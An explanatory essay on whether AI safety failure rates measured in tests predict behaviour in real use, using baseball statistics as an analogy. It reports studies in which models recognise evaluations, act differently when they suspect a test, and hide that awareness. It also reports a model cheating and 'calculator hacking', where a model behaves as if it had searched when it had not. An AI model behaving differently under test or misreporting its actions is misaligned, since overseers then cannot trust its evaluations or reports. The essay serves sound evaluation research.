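*How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes C3LLM, a framework that puts lower and upper bounds on how often whole conversations end in a harmful answer. It links related prompts in a network, draws random conversations from it, and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval from the number that end in harmful answers. For one kind of cybercrime conversation, the lower bound for DeepSeek-R1 was above 70%. The bounds apply only to conversations that the network can produce. Because the upper bound still comes from counting failures, getting the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval below 1 in 100,000 would take about 369,000 conversations without a failure.

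## Whether a measured rate carries over to real use

Every interval so far describes one version of a model on prompts like those in the test. Users will send other prompts, often to a later version. Baseball analysts have a similar problem when they use a player's April record to predict the rest of his season.

Russell Carleton, whose 2012 thresholds many writers had used for such predictions, warned against this in Baseball Prospectus (2017). His threshold of 60 turns at bat for strikeout rate came from comparing two sets of turns from the same games, which had a correlation of 0.70. Successive blocks of 60 turns had a correlation of only about 0.50, and the blocks had to be a little over 150 turns long to reach 0.70. By the second block, the batter is older, faces different pitchers and may have a new approach or an injury.

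Carleton concluded that circumstances matter as much as talent. That is probably too strong, because the disputed halving in his 2012 calculation explains most of the gap. He also found that the first 60 turns of a season predicted the eighth block of 60 about as well as the second.

Reliability describes how well a record would repeat under the same conditions, so predicting results under new conditions requires evidence about how much the change affects them. For an AI model, the change from a test to real use can be much larger than the change from April to May.

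### Test prompts and real requests

A clean record on one set of prompts places no upper bound on the failure rate for another, unless the tester assumes something about how the two sets are related. Kaur shows this with a model that fails on every prompt of one kind and never on any other. If that kind is very rare in the test but makes up most of real use, the model can pass a long test and then fail most users.

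One possible assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in real use as in the test. If the model also responds to each prompt the same way in both settings, its failure rate in real use is at most c times its test failure rate. With c = 5, the 1% bound from 300 clean trials becomes a 5% bound for real use.

The test may also leave out some kinds of request. If these make up 2% of real use, and the test represents the rest well, the bound is about 3%, because the model could fail on every omitted request. More trials of the same test cannot bring the bound below 2%.

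Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average similarity, measured by shared words, was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between them and the real queries. Measured by meaning, it was 0.19 and 0.055.

Benchmarks of harmful requests naturally differ from ordinary use, which makes up most of LMSYS-Chat-1M. The more important comparison is with real attacks. The benchmarks may resemble those, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

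### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether its purpose was to get a task done or to assess the AI. A model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Needham and colleagues (2025) had found scores of up to 83% with an earlier set of transcripts.

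*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer difference at OpenAI. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seemed to recognize most of the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

Both studies asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often a model notices a test unprompted or acts on it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

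- *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The episodes may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence on outcomes overall.
- The added line that cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% is better evidence of cause and effect, but peralice tried it in only one environment.
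- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. Six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles less well in tests than in comparable real tasks. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured did, and the right and wrong explanations had opposite effects.

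The direction of the bias may therefore depend on what purpose the model infers for the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning on safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the user as testing its ability to follow instructions than when it described the user as testing its boundaries. Inserting such descriptions into the reasoning shifted compliance in the predicted direction in 10 of 11 cases.

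Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the share of tests in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activations of six open models distinguished test prompts from real ones, although at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of this distinction.

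Developers with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it is aware of being tested, but they can't correct a failure rate just by knowing how often those signs occur. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

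### Why more trials don't remove the bias

If the failure rate in the test is p and the rate in real use differs from it by b, the expected squared error of the observed rate is

$$b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

More trials shrink only the second term. Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests in real use but on 0.5% of the same requests in a test, so the bias b is 1.5 percentage points. With 23 or more trials, the bias contributes more to the expected squared error than luck does.

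A longer test can be more misleading. One failure in 200 trials gives a 95% interval that reaches 2.8%, so it still includes the true rate of 2%. Fifty failures in 10,000 trials give an interval from 0.37% to 0.66%, which excludes it.

In the worst case, trials that the model recognises as tests provide no evidence about its behaviour with users. If it recognises 99% of them, a run of 300 clean trials contains about three informative ones, and three clean trials give an upper bound of 63%. The tester would need about 5,900 trials to get 59 informative ones, and no number would be enough if the model recognised every trial.

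### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams and colleagues reduced both problems by testing new models on real conversations. They cut off each conversation with an earlier model after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models. By three measures, GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in these tests was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use.

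The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at that model's real results. Across three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of prompts that had caused failures before.

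For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

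Even a large sample of real conversations can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### When the model changes

Providers often update models without changing their names. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

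Harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals more clearly in Kaplan's other tests. Training on correct medical advice lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. It lowered the rate for Qwen3.5-9B, run with step-by-step reasoning switched off, by 31 points.

Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one release than between successive ones. Changes in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and in what users ask may explain part of this.

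Sports analysts give older results less weight because players' talent changes. The Hardball Times estimates that hitters' true on-base talent has a correlation of about 0.999 from one day to the next. That implies a correlation of about 0.97 after a month and 0.84 after 180 days, so last month's results are still a good guide to current talent.

An AI model's behaviour can change abruptly with an update, so it makes more sense to discount old results by the number of updates than by the number of days. Suppose a developer runs 300 trials on each version and halves the weight of all earlier results at every update. The total weight is then

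$$300\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots\right) = 600$$

The record never counts for more than 600 trials, however long it gets. The right discount depends on how much past updates changed the failure rate, which the developer has to measure. Discounting is suitable only for estimating the failure rate. An upper bound on the current version's rate should use only that version's trials, because a clean record for the old version doesn't rule out failures in the new one.

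### Finding an unannounced change

If outside testers don't know when a model changed, they have to search for the date, and the search can produce false alarms. In *Tractable Algorithms for Changepoint Detection in Player Performance Metrics*, Glazer (2025) deals with this by splitting each baseball player's record. Glazer uses the odd-numbered pitches to find the most likely date of a change and the even-numbered ones to test whether the player's rate differed before and after it.

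Glazer looked for changes in how often 647 batters swung at pitches outside the strike zone. Using the same pitches to find a change and to test it flagged 72% of the batters, while using separate pitches for each step flagged 8%, or 50 batters. Some of those 50 are probably false alarms, because a test at the 5% level could flag up to about 32 batters even if nobody had changed. Of the changes flagged using separate pitches, 62% fell between May and August, so waiting for a new season would have missed most of them.

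The method also needs a minimum size of change. Without one, it flagged changes in fastball speed for 91% of starting pitchers in 2024, because even tiny changes are statistically significant with so many pitches. Glazer then checked 11 pitchers who had moved from relief to starting, which usually lowers their speed. With a minimum of one mile per hour, the method detected a change in seven of the 11, compared with 23% of starters generally. With a minimum of half a mile per hour, it detected a change in ten.

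Testing AI models is harder when failures are rare. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% with 80% power takes about 2,320 trials before the change and the same number after it, even if the date of the change is known. Splitting the record in half doubles both numbers.

Kaplan's instrument for detecting drift compares known versions of a model. Kaplan first checked it by running the same version twice, then fine-tuned models on medical advice, some of it harmful, to see how large a change the instrument could detect. With 30 questions in six wordings each, it could detect shifts of about 3 to 11 points in how often a model turned down unneeded resources or accepted human oversight.

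The result depended greatly on whether the model's reasoning was on. After training in which 75% of the advice was harmful, Qwen3.5-9B turned down unneeded resources 1.2 percentage points less often with reasoning on, which was within the noise. With reasoning off, the drop was 30.4 points. Passing the test with reasoning on would therefore be poor evidence of how the model behaves in an app that turns reasoning off to save money.

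An overall score can also obscure a change in one kind of behaviour. In a small preliminary run, the score for turning down resources fell by about 18 points, but the total across seven kinds of behaviour showed no clear shift. Kaplan tested only two small models, and did not test real provider updates or models that deliberately hide changes.

### Checks that testers can make

Testers can hold back whole families of attack, such as role-play or requests in code, while they develop the test and the model's safeguards. Kaur recommends reporting the gap between success rates for familiar and new attacks. Each family counts as one trial, so if none of ten independently chosen families works, the upper bound is 26%, the same as for ten clean campaigns.

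Developers can also test on a random sample of real traffic, with users' identifying details removed, and compare their forecasts with what happens after release. Outside testers can use public conversations instead, as Williams and colleagues did with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Ordinary traffic contains few deliberate attacks, so developers still need red-teaming as well.

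Real traffic also helps show whether a test looks artificial. Reflection compared how often its model Beam mentioned being tested during safety evaluations with how often it did so during real use. The rates were similar except in the test of attacks on its safeguards, so those results are the most doubtful. Similar rates are only mildly reassuring, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

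Developers should retest after any change to the model, its system prompt, its filters or its reasoning settings. Under Kaplan's procedure, they would run the old and new versions twice each on the same server, with reasoning both on and off. They should also include new prompts, in case training has taught the model to pass the old ones.

Each new version also needs a non-inferiority test against a fixed reference version, not just against the one before it. Otherwise, ten updates could each pass a test that allows a margin of one percentage point and together raise the failure rate from 1% to nearly 11%.
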